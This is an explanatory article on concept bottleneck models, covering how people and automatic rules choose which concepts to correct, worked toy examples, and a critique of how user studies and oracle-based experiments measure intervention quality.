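# Who selects the right concepts to edit in a model: user studies of human and automatic intervention

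## Editing a model's concepts and judging who chose well

A concept bottleneck model is a machine-learning model that produces its answer in two steps. It first estimates the extent to which certain properties that a person can name, called concepts, are present in an input, and then computes the answer from those estimates alone. For a photograph of a bird, the model might produce one number for "red wing patch" and another for "black body", and work out the species from these numbers. Since every number has a name, someone looking at the same photograph can notice a wrong one and replace it, which is called an intervention, and the model then computes a new answer.

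Bird models commonly have more than a hundred concepts, too many to check for every picture, so some have to be selected. A person can select them using knowledge of the subject, or a selection rule, which is an algorithm, can decide which concepts to change without asking a person. Researchers have tried both since 2020, but their results are hard to compare, partly because a single edit involves several decisions and partly because the studies score edits differently.

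### From input to concepts to label

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) revived an older idea under this name in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. A function g turns an input x into k concept values, ĉ = g(x), and a function f turns those values into a predicted label, so the whole model is ŷ = f(g(x)). It is called a "bottleneck" because f receives information about the input only through ĉ. They built one model that grades arthritis in knee X-rays from 10 concepts, such as narrowing of the joint space, and another that sorts photographs into 200 bird species using 112 concepts, such as wing colour. The bird photographs, a collection known as CUB, became the field's usual test. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) found them in 72 of 123 papers published since 2020.

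In many of these models, f is linear. Training sets a weight for each pair of concept and class. A class's score is the weighted sum of the concept values, and the model predicts the class with the highest score.

To get concept values, Koh and colleagues needed training images that people had annotated with every concept. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, started from an already trained network instead. For each concept, they collected images with and without it and trained a simple classifier to separate the two groups in the network's internal representation. The direction that separates the groups represents the concept, and an input's concept value is its position along that direction. Where they had no example images, they used a text description of the concept. Neither method guarantees that a concept value measures what the concept's name suggests,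 so Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) are right to call concepts only "ideally human-understandable" in their survey of the field, *What's in the Bottle?*

### One bird, two possible corrections

Take a toy model with two concepts and two species:

- score for "red-winged blackbird" = 3 × red wing patch + 1 × black body
- score for "crow" = 2 × black body

A photograph shows a red-winged blackbird with its wing in shadow. The model estimates 0.2 for the wing patch and 0.9 for the black body. The blackbird score is 0.6 + 0.9 = 1.5 and the crow score is 1.8, so the model predicts a crow.

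Both estimates are too low, since both true values are 1. Suppose there is time to correct only one. Correcting the wing patch gives the blackbird a score of 3.9 and the crow 1.8, so the label becomes correct. Correcting the body gives the blackbird 1.6 and the crow 2.0, so the label stays wrong, and the crow's lead grows from 0.3 to 0.4 even though the correction is accurate.

Subtracting the crow's score from the blackbird's shows why. The difference is 3 × wing patch − 1 × black body. Correcting a concept changes this difference by the size of the error times the concept's weight: 0.8 × 3 = +2.4 for the wing patch and 0.1 × (−1) = −0.1 for the body. Choosing well therefore requires knowing where the model's values are wrong and how much each value affects the choice between the competing labels. A birdwatcher can easily see that the model missed the wing patch but usually doesn't know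 the weights. An algorithm has the exact weights but, without the true values, can only estimate where the errors are. Much of the disagreement over who should choose is about which of these gaps does more harm on a given task.

### Changing one prediction or changing the model

Both corrections above are local interventions: they change concept values for one input without changing the model. They also don't change anything in the world. For example, Koh and colleagues note that swelling in a knee might accompany arthritis without causing it. Correcting the model's value for swelling can still improve its prediction, even though reducing the swelling would not cure the arthritis.

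Yuksekgonul and colleagues distinguish local interventions from global edits, which change the model's weights and so its behaviour on every input. In the toy model, a global edit could lower the crow's weight on "black body". The table shows the effect on the blackbird photograph and on a photograph of a real crow, for which the model estimates 0.05 and 0.95.

| Change | Blackbird photo: blackbird vs crow score | Predicted label | Crow photo: blackbird vs crow score | Predicted label |
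|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 vs 1.8 | crow | 1.10 vs 1.90 | crow |
| Wing patch set to 1 (local) | 3.9 vs 1.8 | blackbird | unchanged | crow |
| Black body set to 1 (local) | 1.6 vs 2.0 | crow | unchanged | crow |
| Crow weight cut from 2 to 1.5 (global) | 1.5 vs 1.35 | blackbird | 1.10 vs 1.43 | crow |
| Crow weight cut from 2 to 1 (global) | 1.5 vs 0.9 | blackbird | 1.10 vs 0.95 | blackbird |

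The edit in the last row corrects the prediction for the photograph that prompted it, but it makes the model fail on crows, because the blackbird score can then never fall below the crow score. A global edit therefore needs testing on inputs other than the one it was made to fix.

*Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) edits a real image classifier both for a single image and globally. Setting the wrongly active concept "a hat" to zero corrected the label of one misclassified image. Each global edit raised the weight between a concept and the correct class and lowered the weight between that concept and the wrongly predicted class by the same amount. One such edit used "a green color" to move a prediction from cricket to grasshopper. The paper reports five beneficial global edits, which changed 10 of 4.5 million weights and raised accuracy by 4.2% on the 500 validation images of the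 affected classes. Because these five are the edits that worked, the result does not show how often a person's choice of edit helps.

The most studied global edit is pruning, which sets a concept's weight for a class to zero. It suits spurious concepts, which appear with a class in the training data but not where the model is used. If every training image of a table also contains a dog, the model learns to give "dog" weight for "table" and becomes less accurate on tables without dogs. Such a mismatch between training data and later data is called a distribution shift.

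Global edits also change how much local ones can achieve afterwards. Skirzyński and colleagues built a benchmark of computer-drawn robots whose body parts serve as concepts. They wrote the labelling rule themselves, so they know which concepts matter. The model's detector for "has knees" did no better than chance. When the researchers forbade a negative weight on that concept, training set the weight to zero, and the model became more accurate when nobody corrected any concepts. But correcting every concept then improved accuracy by only 1 to 2 percentage points, compared with about 8 for the model that still used knees. The edit had removed a source of noise, but it also kept the model from using human corrections to the concept where they would have helped most.

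### Three decisions inside one edit

An intervention involves three decisions: which concept to edit, what value to give it, and whether to accept the resulting prediction. Papers often report all three as one act, "the user intervenes", although each can go wrong on its own. The birdwatcher may correctly pick the wing patch but enter 0.25 because of the shadow. The blackbird then scores 1.65, still short of 1.8. Or she may enter 1, which switches the model's prediction to blackbird, but keep "crow" as her answer because she trusts her first impression.

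No person made any of these decisions in the 2020 experiments of Koh and colleagues. An oracle, a simulated helper with information that a real user would lack, supplied the true concept values. The concepts came in a computed or random order, and the new prediction was accepted automatically. Koh and colleagues said that the oracle stood in for a domain expert and that showing a real benefit would take more careful human studies. The shortcut is still common. The tests in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) also overwrite predicted concepts with true ones and plot accuracy against the number of concept groups corrected. Such curves show how a model responds to perfect corrections, but they don't measure whether people would make them.

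Studies with human participants differ in which decisions they leave to the participant. In a 2022 study by Yuksekgonul and colleagues, participants only chose which concepts to edit. Each edit set the concept's weight to zero, and participants did not learn how their edits had affected accuracy until they had finished every scenario. In *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* (Collins, Barker and colleagues, 2023), participants did not choose the concepts. The paper studied the values they gave and objected to the habit of treating people as always certain and correct. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026), participants chose concepts, set their values and then gave their own classification. Each concept was either on or off, so one click both chose a concept and set its value. The data therefore cannot show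 whether a participant chose the wrong concept or set the wrong value.

In the robot benchmark, a fixed procedure picks the concepts, so the results show how much the value matters by itself. Skirzyński and colleagues compared a simulated expert with a language model that looked at the picture, each right about 80% of the time. The expert's answers recovered 42% of the gain from perfect answers, while the language model's recovered only 11%. The expert's errors were spread evenly across the concepts, but the language model's were concentrated on the knees, the concept that needed correcting most often. When the researchers swapped the two sets of answers for that concept, the gains swapped too.

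Acceptance gets the least attention. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), experts said they gave the model's predictions little weight, and only about half of their edits corrected an error. The paper suggests that participants also edited to learn how the model behaves. If so, an edit that corrects nothing may still have served its purpose, and an excellent edit may not change the final answer.

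### What counts as a good choice

Task accuracy after the edit is the most direct measure, and it may be enough for someone who only wants correct labels. But it depends on which inputs are scored, and the ruinous last row of the table would look like a success on blackbird photographs alone. Task accuracy can also fall when a correction is right. A concept value such as 0.37 may carry information about the label beyond what the concept's name says, which is called concept leakage. If f has learned to use that information, replacing 0.37 with 0 destroys it. In one of the robot experiments, where software had labelled the concepts, correcting every concept to its true value lowered a model's accuracy from 71.9% to 53.6%. To find the cause, Skirzyński and colleagues rounded the models' concept values to 0 or 1. This changed no answer about any concept, yet accuracy fell by a similar amount.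 If a person had made those corrections, the drop in task accuracy would have been counted against them, even though the fault was in the model.

Concept accuracy avoids that by measuring only whether the concept values are right. Its weakness shows in the toy example, where setting the body to 1 improves the concept values but leaves the label wrong. Koh and colleagues found in 2020 that even task and concept accuracy together were not enough to tell how well a model would respond to edits. One reason, according to *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025), is that a model can predict concepts correctly while its label depends on other information. The paper tests for this by making wrong edits as well as right ones. If the label depends on the concepts, the right edits should improve it and the wrong ones should make it worse.

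The concept label a study counts as right may also not match what the photograph shows. Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same concept labels by majority vote, so a bird photographed from behind may be labeled as having a striped breast that nobody can see. A participant who reports that no stripes are visible is then marked wrong. Bogani and colleagues dealt with this by choosing photographs that showed all the concepts and checking the labels by hand. In studies that don't do this, concept accuracy partly measures how well participants guess the annotators' conventions.

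The accuracy of person and model together is how often the person's final answer is right after they see the model's output. It is the closest of these measures to what a hospital or a wildlife survey would care about, and the only one that accounts for acceptance. Interpreting it requires the right control groups. Bogani and colleagues had four groups: people without help, people who saw the predicted label, people who also saw the concepts, and people who could edit them. Without the label-only group, researchers could not rule out that an improvement over unaided people came from the label alone. A participant who recognises the bird at once will also answer correctly whatever they do to the concept values, so a high score alone does not show that the concepts were well chosen.

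Some studies compare the concepts that people and an algorithm pick. Agreement shows shared criteria, and it can be useful to know that an algorithm's selection looks sensible to humans. But both can favour the same misleading concept. Some overlap also arises by chance. If a person and an algorithm each mark three concepts out of ten at random, they will share 0.9 of a concept on average. Agreement with annotations is a better indicator of skill. Bogani and colleagues measured it by comparing how often participants edited values that contradicted the annotation with how often they edited values that matched it.

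The remaining measure is ratings, in which people report how much they trust the model, how confident they are, or how sensible the concepts seem. Ratings help indicate whether people would use the system, but they are weak evidence that people chose well, since a person can be confident in a bad edit. Bogani and colleagues observe that participants in earlier studies found concept explanations informative and easy to interpret, but that most of those studies never measured how well the person and model performed together.

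### What a fair comparison requires

Whoever gets more edits tends to look like the better chooser. In the toy model, a helper with two corrections repairs the photograph every time (4.0 against 2.0), even without knowing which concept matters. Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023) therefore compared selection rules at the same number of corrected concepts in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*.

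A comparison of human and automatic selection has to define "one edit". The answer to "what colour is the wing?" can set the values for red wing, black wing and several others at once, and Shin and colleagues treat correcting such a group separately from correcting a single concept. They also distinguish a fixed number of edits per input from a total shared across a batch, which lets the chooser use more edits on the hard cases. A person working under one arrangement can't be compared directly with a rule working under the other. Equal numbers of edits may also take unequal effort. Shin and colleagues account for both the computer's work and the expert's time in fixing each concept. A person who also chooses the concepts has to read through the list first, and a count of edits leaves that time out.

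The random baseline is needed because some edits help no matter who picks them. With one correction to make in the toy model, a coin toss fixes the label half the time, so a person who repairs half of such photographs has shown no skill at choosing. The baseline has to match the person's conditions closely. For each participant, Yuksekgonul and colleagues randomly drew as many concepts as the participant had removed, from the same ten on the participant's screen, which had the largest positive weights for the class. A random draw from the full list would mostly have picked concepts that mattered little, making the participants look better than they were. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests a procedure that raises the values of all concepts labelled as present. Its control likewise keeps the number of edits per image equal, but scrambles which concept each label belongs to.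 If the scrambled edits helped just as much, the improvement would not depend on what the concepts mean.

An upper limit is also useful. Collins and colleagues used a "skyline" that picks whichever concept will help most, using knowledge that a real selector wouldn't have. Readers can compare a method with both random choice and the skyline to see whether a gain of five points is most of the possible improvement or a small part of it.

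Comparisons most often go wrong when a method uses data it would not have in practice. One rule that Shin and colleagues tested in 2023 corrects the concepts with the largest errors first, which requires the true concept values. It did extremely well, but they note that nobody could use it in practice. Yuksekgonul and colleagues likewise label two of their comparison methods as oracles, because both use data from the setting in which the model will be tested. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses the term "human intervention" more loosely, for a test that takes images from the 20 most misclassified classes and inserts the top-ranked concept of each image's true class into its text description. Accuracy rises by 12 to 14 points. No human chose anything, and the procedure started from the correct answer, so the result shows that the classifier responds to added concepts but doesn't show how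 well a person would pick them.

People also have advantages. They normally see the photograph, while most rules use only the numbers inside the model, and they can draw on whatever they already know about birds, skin or knees. No experiment can remove that knowledge, and trying to would defeat the purpose. But a study can withhold the true labels from both people and rules, give both the same list of concepts, and report what information each had.

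Comparisons of people and automatic rules should also account for how each was prepared. For the knee X-rays, Koh and colleagues computed the order of corrections from a validation set of 3,709 observations with known concept values. Participants in the experiments of Bogani and colleagues had two practice trials and no feedback on their answers. Each arrangement suits its own purpose, but comparing a rule and people prepared in these different ways would mostly measure the difference in preparation. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023), which examines comparisons of people and machines on language tasks, recommends training and paying participants properly and publishing individual answers with information about who gave them. Publishing individual answers would help here too, because an average over all participants can hide a few who choose better than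 any rule and many who choose no better than chance.

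## Automatic rules for choosing which concept to correct

The first corrections to concept bottleneck models followed a fixed order. In 2020, Koh and colleagues corrected each of the ten concepts separately on validation X-rays of knees and ranked the concepts by how much each correction improved the predicted arthritis grade. On the test X-rays, an oracle then supplied the true concept values in that order for every knee.

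The grades ran from 0 to 3. Without corrections, the model's root-mean-square error, roughly the typical size of its mistakes, was above 0.4. Correcting the first two concepts on the list cut it to about 0.3. No radiologist took part in the experiment, but the stored values came mostly from a single radiologist's reading. Koh and colleagues took this as a hint that one radiologist working with the model might do better than either alone.

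For the bird photographs, the researchers had no spare validation images from which to compute an order, so they corrected groups of related concepts, such as all the wing colours, in random order. They had to correct several groups to reduce the error much, and they suspected that many of the corrections were irrelevant to the bird in the photograph. They asked whether a strategy that adapts to each input would do better, and several research teams then built such strategies.

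### How the rules score a concept

Shin and colleagues compared six selection rules in 2023. Each rule gives every concept a score sᵢ and corrects the concepts with the highest scores first. In the formulas, ĉᵢ is the model's estimated probability that concept i is present, cᵢ is the true value, and ŷ is the set of probabilities the model gives to the labels.

- Random order: sᵢ is a random number.
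- Most uncertain first: sᵢ = H(ĉᵢ). H is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is highest when the estimate is 0.5 and zero when it is 0 or 1.
- Largest error first: sᵢ = |ĉᵢ − cᵢ|. Only an oracle can apply it.
- Largest contribution first: sᵢ = Σⱼ |ĉᵢ × ∂fⱼ/∂ĉᵢ|. This is the concept's value times the sensitivity of each class score to it, added up over the classes. Algorithms that remove concepts instead of correcting them can use similar gradients.
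- Largest expected change first: sᵢ = (1 − ĉᵢ) × D(ŷ if cᵢ = 0, ŷ) + ĉᵢ × D(ŷ if cᵢ = 1, ŷ). D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more.
- Largest expected gain in certainty first: sᵢ = H(ŷ) − [(1 − ĉᵢ) × H(ŷ if cᵢ = 0) + ĉᵢ × H(ŷ if cᵢ = 1)]. Shin and colleagues print this formula with the opposite sign, which contradicts their description of the rule in words.

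For each concept, the expected-change and certainty rules both recompute the label probabilities with the concept set to 0 and again with it set to 1, then weight the two results by the probability the model assigns to each value. With k concepts, this takes 2k + 2 runs of the label predictor f, or 226 runs for the 112 bird concepts. Shin and colleagues measured about 0.03 milliseconds per run, so all 226 take less than 7 milliseconds, while a person needs about 0.7 seconds to annotate one concept.

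### Two rules applied to one photograph

The toy model from the previous section shows how the rules can disagree. It scores "red-winged blackbird" as 3 × red wing patch + 1 × black body, and "crow" as 2 × black body. Suppose the model estimates 0.2 for the wing patch and 0.6 for the body in a new photograph of a blackbird. Both species then score 1.2, so the softmax function, which is the usual way to convert scores into probabilities, gives each 50%.

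| | Red wing patch | Black body |
|---|---|---|
| Model's estimate | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Uncertainty of the estimate | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Probability of blackbird if the concept is absent | 35% | 65% |
| Probability of blackbird if the concept is present | 92% | 40% |
| Expected change in the label probabilities | 0.116 | 0.029 |
| Blackbird vs crow score after correction to the true value, 1 | 3.6 vs 1.2 | 1.6 vs 2.0 |

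Most-uncertain-first selects the body, because its probability of 0.6 is closer to 0.5 than the wing patch's 0.2. The model then predicts a crow. Largest-expected-change selects the wing patch, and the model then predicts a blackbird. A wing patch has a low probability, but finding one would change the label prediction so much that its expected change is still larger than the body's.

Largest-contribution-first also picks the wrong concept here. It scores the wing patch at 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 and the body at 0.6 × (1 + 2) = 1.8. A weakness of this rule is that it multiplies by the estimate, so a concept that the model has missed completely scores zero however large its weight.

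The expected-change rule can also miss errors. If the shadow on the wing were deeper and the model estimated the patch at 0.02, the expected change would be 0.014 for the wing patch and 0.028 for the body. Both rules would then select the body, and correcting it would leave the crow ahead by 2.0 to 1.06. The rules rely only on the model's confidence, so they tend to miss errors that the model makes confidently. A birdwatcher who can make out the red patch would notice the error in this example immediately.

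Shin and colleagues saw a version of this in synthetic data in 2023. When they added so much noise to the inputs that the model predicted concepts very poorly, correcting the most uncertain concepts first became less effective than the other rules. They think this happened because uncertainty was a poor indicator of where the errors were.

### Combining uncertainty, influence and cost

If a concept is worth correcting only when the model is unsure of it and the label depends on it, a rule can simply add the two considerations together. Chauhan, Tiwari and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models*, did this in a rule called CooP, short for Cooperative Prediction:

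score = α × uncertainty + β × influence − γ × cost

Uncertainty is again the entropy of the concept estimate. Influence is the difference between the predicted label's current probability and its expected probability once the concept is known. Cost is whatever it takes to obtain the answer. The researchers scale uncertainty and influence from 0 to 1 and tune the weights α, β and γ on validation data. They also adjust the concept estimates beforehand to match observed frequencies. The algorithm recomputes the scores after each answer, so an answer can change which concept it picks next.

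Unlike Shin and colleagues' expected change, the influence term averages the possible outcomes before measuring the size of the difference, so opposite changes can cancel. In the toy example, learning about the body would either raise the probability of a blackbird by 15 percentage points or lower it by 10. Weighted by their likelihoods, these changes nearly cancel, and the influence is only 0.001, compared with 0.033 for the wing patch. A concept can therefore matter a good deal to the label and still have a very low influence score. CooP's choice between the body and the wing patch would depend on the tuned weights. On the bird photographs, at least, the combination worked better in the 2022 tests than uncertainty or influence alone, and each of those worked better than a fixed order.

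Chauhan and colleagues tested CooP in 2022 on bird images, knee X-rays and CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays with 13 concepts. A fixed order computed on validation data beat random order on all three, and CooP beat the fixed order. The size of CooP's gain is less clear, because for five corrections the abstract reports 5–10% over "competitive baselines", while the results section reports 20–25% over any fixed order.

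A more elaborate method used reinforcement learning to learn, through trial and reward, which concepts to request. It did slightly better than CooP on knees after the first few corrections but no better than random order on chest X-rays. An oracle that used the true label to find the most helpful concept at each step did noticeably better than all of these methods, so CooP misses much of the possible improvement.

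The cost term matters most in medicine, where some concepts are much harder to judge than others. For the chest X-rays, Chauhan and colleagues asked domain experts how difficult each concept was to annotate and assigned costs of 1, 3 or 10. Using these costs to choose concepts gave better predictions for the same total cost than ignoring them.

### How the rules ranked

In Shin and colleagues' 2023 comparison, only the oracle, which corrects the largest errors first, was best in every case. On the bird dataset, halving the label error took 43 corrected concepts in random order and 12 when correcting the most uncertain concepts first. When each correction covered a whole group of related concepts, it took 11 and 7 of the 28 groups, respectively. A person can often settle a group with one answer, so the smaller gap is probably closer to the effort the uncertainty rule would save in practice.

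SkinCon is a collection of skin photographs, which the model classified as benign or malignant using 22 concepts. Largest-expected-change did best there, but its lead over random order was smaller than the gaps on the birds. Correction also had less to offer on SkinCon, where correcting every concept still left an error of around 29%, compared with zero on the birds. A better selection rule can't supply information that is missing from all 22 concepts.

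The certainty rule's performance varied most. In generated data with groups of ten similar classes, it beat every other rule that doesn't use true concept values. Without these groups, it did worse than correcting concepts in random order. Shin and colleagues think reducing uncertainty helps most when the model has to separate similar classes.

The effect of corrections also depended on whether the label predictor f learned from true concept values or from the model's own estimates. Corrections generally helped most when f was trained on true values, as expected, since corrections give it the kind of input it learned from. When f was trained on estimates, the certainty rule did worse than random order on birds, and corrections increased the error on SkinCon under every rule. Koh and colleagues had already found in 2020 that corrections made a model slightly worse when they trained both parts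 together and gave the concepts too little weight.

A rule's rank on one dataset is therefore a poor guide to its rank on another, so users have to test a rule on their own data and model, with random order as the baseline. For most rules, letting some images in a batch receive more corrections than others reduced the error more than dividing the same total equally among them.

### Answers that the photograph does not contain

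Chauhan and colleagues illustrate CooP with two bird photographs. The fixed order selects concepts that the model can infer reasonably well from the picture, such as bill shape and wing colour. CooP selects the colour under the tail, which is in shadow, and the shape of the wings, which are closed. They present this as an advantage, which it is when an oracle makes the corrections. As the previous section explained, the bird labels describe the species, so the oracle can supply a wing shape even when the photograph doesn't show it.

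A model tends to be uncertain about concepts that the photograph hides. A person looking at the same photograph usually can't identify them either, so a rule that selects uncertain concepts will often ask people questions they can't answer. The problem is smaller if people have other information, for instance if they watched the bird fly or can examine the patient. Tests with an oracle can't reveal this problem, because an oracle always has an answer.

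Shin and colleagues showed in 2023 that the bird results depend heavily on using the same labels for every photograph of a species. When they trained a model on each photograph's own labels and corrected its concepts to match those, correcting in random order or most-uncertain-first no longer reduced the error. Largest-error-first still helped, but less than before, and the error started to rise after about ten corrections. Part of this may be noise, since the labels came from individual crowdworkers without expert knowledge of birds. Still, the figure of 12 corrections was measured with labels that describe a typical member of the species.

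The difference matters for unusual birds. Most black terns in the collection have black underparts, but a few have white ones. A model trained on species-wide labels may identify a white-bellied black tern correctly only if it wrongly predicts a black belly. Someone who accurately corrects the belly to white can therefore cause the model to predict the wrong species.

Hidden body parts cause a related problem, because some experiments record a concept as absent when the relevant part is out of view. Shin and colleagues applied such "corrections" to photographs for which the model already had every concept right. The label error grew to more than seven times its starting value, because "no black wing" is false information about a tern whose wing is hidden. An interface for human users would need a "can't tell" option that leaves the model's estimate unchanged.

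### Storing a person's corrections and reusing them

All these rules need a new answer for every correction. If a model repeatedly misreads wings in shadow, a person has to fix the same error again and again. Steinmann, Stammer and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks*, proposed Concept Bottleneck Memory Models, which store corrections and reapply them to similar inputs. They work as follows:

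1. When someone corrects the concepts of an input, the system stores the input's encoding, a list of numbers that the model computes just before its concept values. Inputs that the model processes similarly have similar encodings.
2. With the encoding, it stores which concepts the person changed and the values they entered.
3. For a new input, it finds the closest stored encoding. If the distance is below a threshold, it applies the stored correction. Otherwise it leaves the model's values alone.

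The person still chooses the concepts and their values, and the algorithm chooses which other inputs get the same correction. If the threshold is too strict, the system rarely reuses a correction, and if it is too loose, the system copies corrections onto inputs that they don't fit. Steinmann and colleagues looked for the largest threshold at which the reused corrections did not lower accuracy.

Tests of the idea in 2024 used corrections simulated from the true labels. Two of them used handwritten digits, where the concept is the digit and the label is odd or even. The table shows task accuracy, including that of a version of each model retrained on the data the corrections came from.

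| Test | Original model | With memory | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, with 95% of the nines missing from training | 91.2% | 94.0% | 91.8% |
| Digits with misleading colours | 68.6% | 74.9% | 88.1% |
| Altered bird photographs | 64.8% | 69.1% | 74.7% |

The memory improved the model in all three tests, but retraining did better in two of them. The bird test is weaker evidence of reuse than the digit tests, because Steinmann and colleagues stored corrections for the test photographs and then applied them to copies of the same photographs with changed colours, blur or noise. This shows that a correction can still work after a change in image quality, but not that it carries over to another bird. In the digit tests, the corrections came from different images, and the memory matched inputs on which the model was failing badly. On the digits with missing nines, the model was right on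 22.5% of the matched inputs, and the reused corrections raised this to 93.7%.

A user can look through corrections stored in a memory and delete a wrong one, which is much harder once retraining has built it into the model's weights. Until someone finds the wrong correction, though, the model will repeat it on every similar input. Steinmann and colleagues assume that people answer correctly, but real answers are sometimes uncertain or mistaken.

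The memory can also select inputs for a person to check, by flagging those that resemble earlier mistakes. On bird photographs, correcting the flagged inputs achieved 75.5% of the possible improvement in accuracy, compared with 70.1% when flagging photographs for which the model had low confidence in its label and 34.3% when flagging at random. The memory's 5.4-point lead over label confidence is not much larger than the standard deviation of its result between runs (4.5 points), so label confidence, the simpler method, may be nearly as good on ordinary photographs. The memory detected mistakes much better than label confidence when a coloured patch in the training images had revealed the species.

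### What papers call "human intervention"

The corrections in all these experiments came from stored labels. Koh and colleagues use the word "oracle". Chauhan and colleagues describe questions to "a human collaborator", but their ethics section says they ran no experiments with people. Steinmann and colleagues say in the text that their human interventions are simulated, but one discussion of results refers to "human-generated interventions". Such phrases can easily mislead readers into thinking the experiments tested people's choices, when they tested how a model responds to labels from its own dataset.

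The main experiment in the "Human Intervention" section of *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) also uses labels to choose which concepts to change. As described earlier, it compares raising the concepts labelled as present with raising a randomly permuted set. The table gives the resulting accuracy on CUB and on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs.

| Dataset | No edit | Concepts labelled present | Permuted concepts |
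|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 81.74% | 87.06% | 81.08% |
| CUB | 76.46% | 83.16% | 53.54% |

The control shows that the benefit depends on which concepts are raised. On birds, raising the wrong ones lowered accuracy by 22.9 percentage points, more than three times the gain from raising the right ones. The right edits fixed 60.7% of the wrong predictions but also changed 9.9% of the correct ones. Stronger edits changed more of the correct predictions.

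It is harder to tell whether the gain comes from describing the image correctly. An object detector labeled the concepts in the training images, and it searched only for concepts from a list written for the image's true class. If the test images were labeled the same way, every raised concept was a hint at the true class. Permuting the concepts removes both the hint and the correct description, so this control can't show which one produced the gain. A stricter control would raise concepts that are on the true class's list but not visible in the image. If those helped almost as much, most of the gain would come from knowing the class.

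*Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests "human intervention" by adding the correct class's top-ranked concept to the image's description, so it openly uses the correct answer to choose the edit. The researchers rank a class's concepts by deleting phrases from descriptions and measuring how far the class's score falls. This makes the edit even more likely to succeed, because the top concept is the one with the most measured influence in favour of the class. Even so, accuracy on the bird images in the test rose from 41.7% to only 55.5%. A person would have to know the species to follow this procedure, and would then have no need to edit the description.

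## Practitioners remove misleading concepts from an image classifier

In a 2022 user study by Yuksekgonul and colleagues, thirty volunteers looked at the concepts that an image classifier used for one class and removed the ones they expected to mislead it on new photographs. Their removals raised accuracy on that class by about ten percentage points, while removing the same number of concepts at random lowered it slightly. When another team repeated the study in 2024, the participants' removals made the models worse, and so did removals by an algorithm with access to the test data.

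### Adding concepts to a finished network

The already trained network inside a post-hoc concept bottleneck model turns an image into an embedding e, a list of numbers that summarises the image. Each concept's direction is a vector vᵢ in the same space, and the concept's value for the image is

ĉᵢ = (e · vᵢ) / ‖vᵢ‖²

Unlike a probability, this value can be negative.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues found the vector from example images by fitting a linear support vector machine to 50 pairs of images per concept, which finds the flat boundary that best separates images with the concept from images without it. The vector is perpendicular to that boundary. The images can come from another dataset, so nobody has to annotate the training images. They found the vector from text using CLIP, a network that places pictures and text in a shared space, so the embedding of the word "stripes" can serve as the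 vector. For this method, they took the concept names from ConceptNet, a public database of everyday facts. They looked up each class the model had to recognise and kept the terms listed as its parts, properties, materials or broader categories.

Training minimises the prediction error plus a penalty on the weights w between concepts and classes:

λ / (N × K) × [α × Σ|w| + (1 − α) × Σw²]

N is the number of concepts, K is the number of classes, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With α at 0.99, the penalty is almost entirely on the absolute values of the weights, which pushes many weights to zero. Each class then depends on a fairly short list of concepts that a person can read.

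The conversion can reduce accuracy. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, the original network was right 70.1% of the time. The concept version was right 52.0% of the time with the first set of concepts and 60.0% with concepts named in words. Yuksekgonul and colleagues therefore also built a hybrid model. They froze the concept part and trained a second linear predictor, which reads the embedding directly, to make up for what the concepts miss. This raised accuracy to 68.0% with the first set of concepts and 69.1% with those named in words. However, editing the concepts doesn't change the second predictor's contribution to the label.

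### How pruning changes a class's score

Pruning gives each removed concept the new weight

w̃ᵢ = 0

The second kind of edit also enlarges the weights that remain. If P is the set of removed concepts and R the set of remaining ones, each remaining weight becomes

w̃ᵢ = wᵢ × (1 + Σ|w in P| / Σ|w in R|)

The absolute weights then add up to the same total as before, so having fewer concepts doesn't weaken the class relative to the others. For simplicity, the experiments pruned only positive weights.

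In the earlier example, tables always appear with dogs in training. Suppose the class "table" has a weight of 2 for "dog", 1 for "legs" and 1 for "flat top". Pruning "dog" leaves the two weights of 1. Rescaling multiplies both by 1 + 2/2 = 2, which restores the total of 4. The table shows how these changes affect the "table" score on three invented photographs. The rival class "bed" scores 0.8 on each.

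| Photograph | Values for dog, legs, flat top | Unedited | Pruned | Pruned and rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table without a dog | −0.3, 0.6, 0.5 | 0.5 (bed) | 1.1 (table) | 2.2 (table) |
| Another table without a dog | 0.1, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.9 (table) | 0.7 (bed) | 1.4 (table) |
| Bed | −0.2, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.1 (bed) | 0.5 (bed) | 1.0 (table) |

Pruning changes the class's score by −wᵢ × ĉᵢ. Since the weight is positive, the score rises only where the concept's value is negative, as it is for the first table. The second table has a slightly positive value for "dog" even though there is no dog in the picture, so pruning lowers the score that kept its label correct. Rescaling makes up for that loss, but it can also raise the class's score too much, and the model then labels the bed as a table.

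### When the spurious concept is known

Before involving any participants, Yuksekgonul and colleagues pruned concepts they knew to be spurious. They built ten scenarios from MetaShift, a collection of photographs grouped by what else appears in them. In each scenario, a model learned to tell five classes apart, and one class appeared with a particular object in training and a different one in testing. For example, tables appeared with dogs in the training photographs and with cats in the test photographs. For comparison, the researchers also fine-tuned the model, continuing its training on photographs from the test setting.

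| | Concept model | Hybrid model |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 65.6% | 65.7% |
| Pruned | 68.6% | 67.2% |
| Pruned and rescaled | 75.0% | 71.3% |
| Fine-tuned | 85.9% | 86.1% |

Pruning the right concept raised accuracy by only three points on average unless the researchers also rescaled the weights. In the appendix, which lists the scenarios separately, pruning alone raised the concept model's accuracy in five, left it unchanged in two and lowered it in three. The accuracies after pruning alone average 67.7% there, slightly below the 68.6% in the main text. Pruning with rescaling raised accuracy in eight scenarios and lowered it in none. Most of the accuracies move in steps of two points, equivalent to one photograph in a test set of 50, so the smaller differences mean little.

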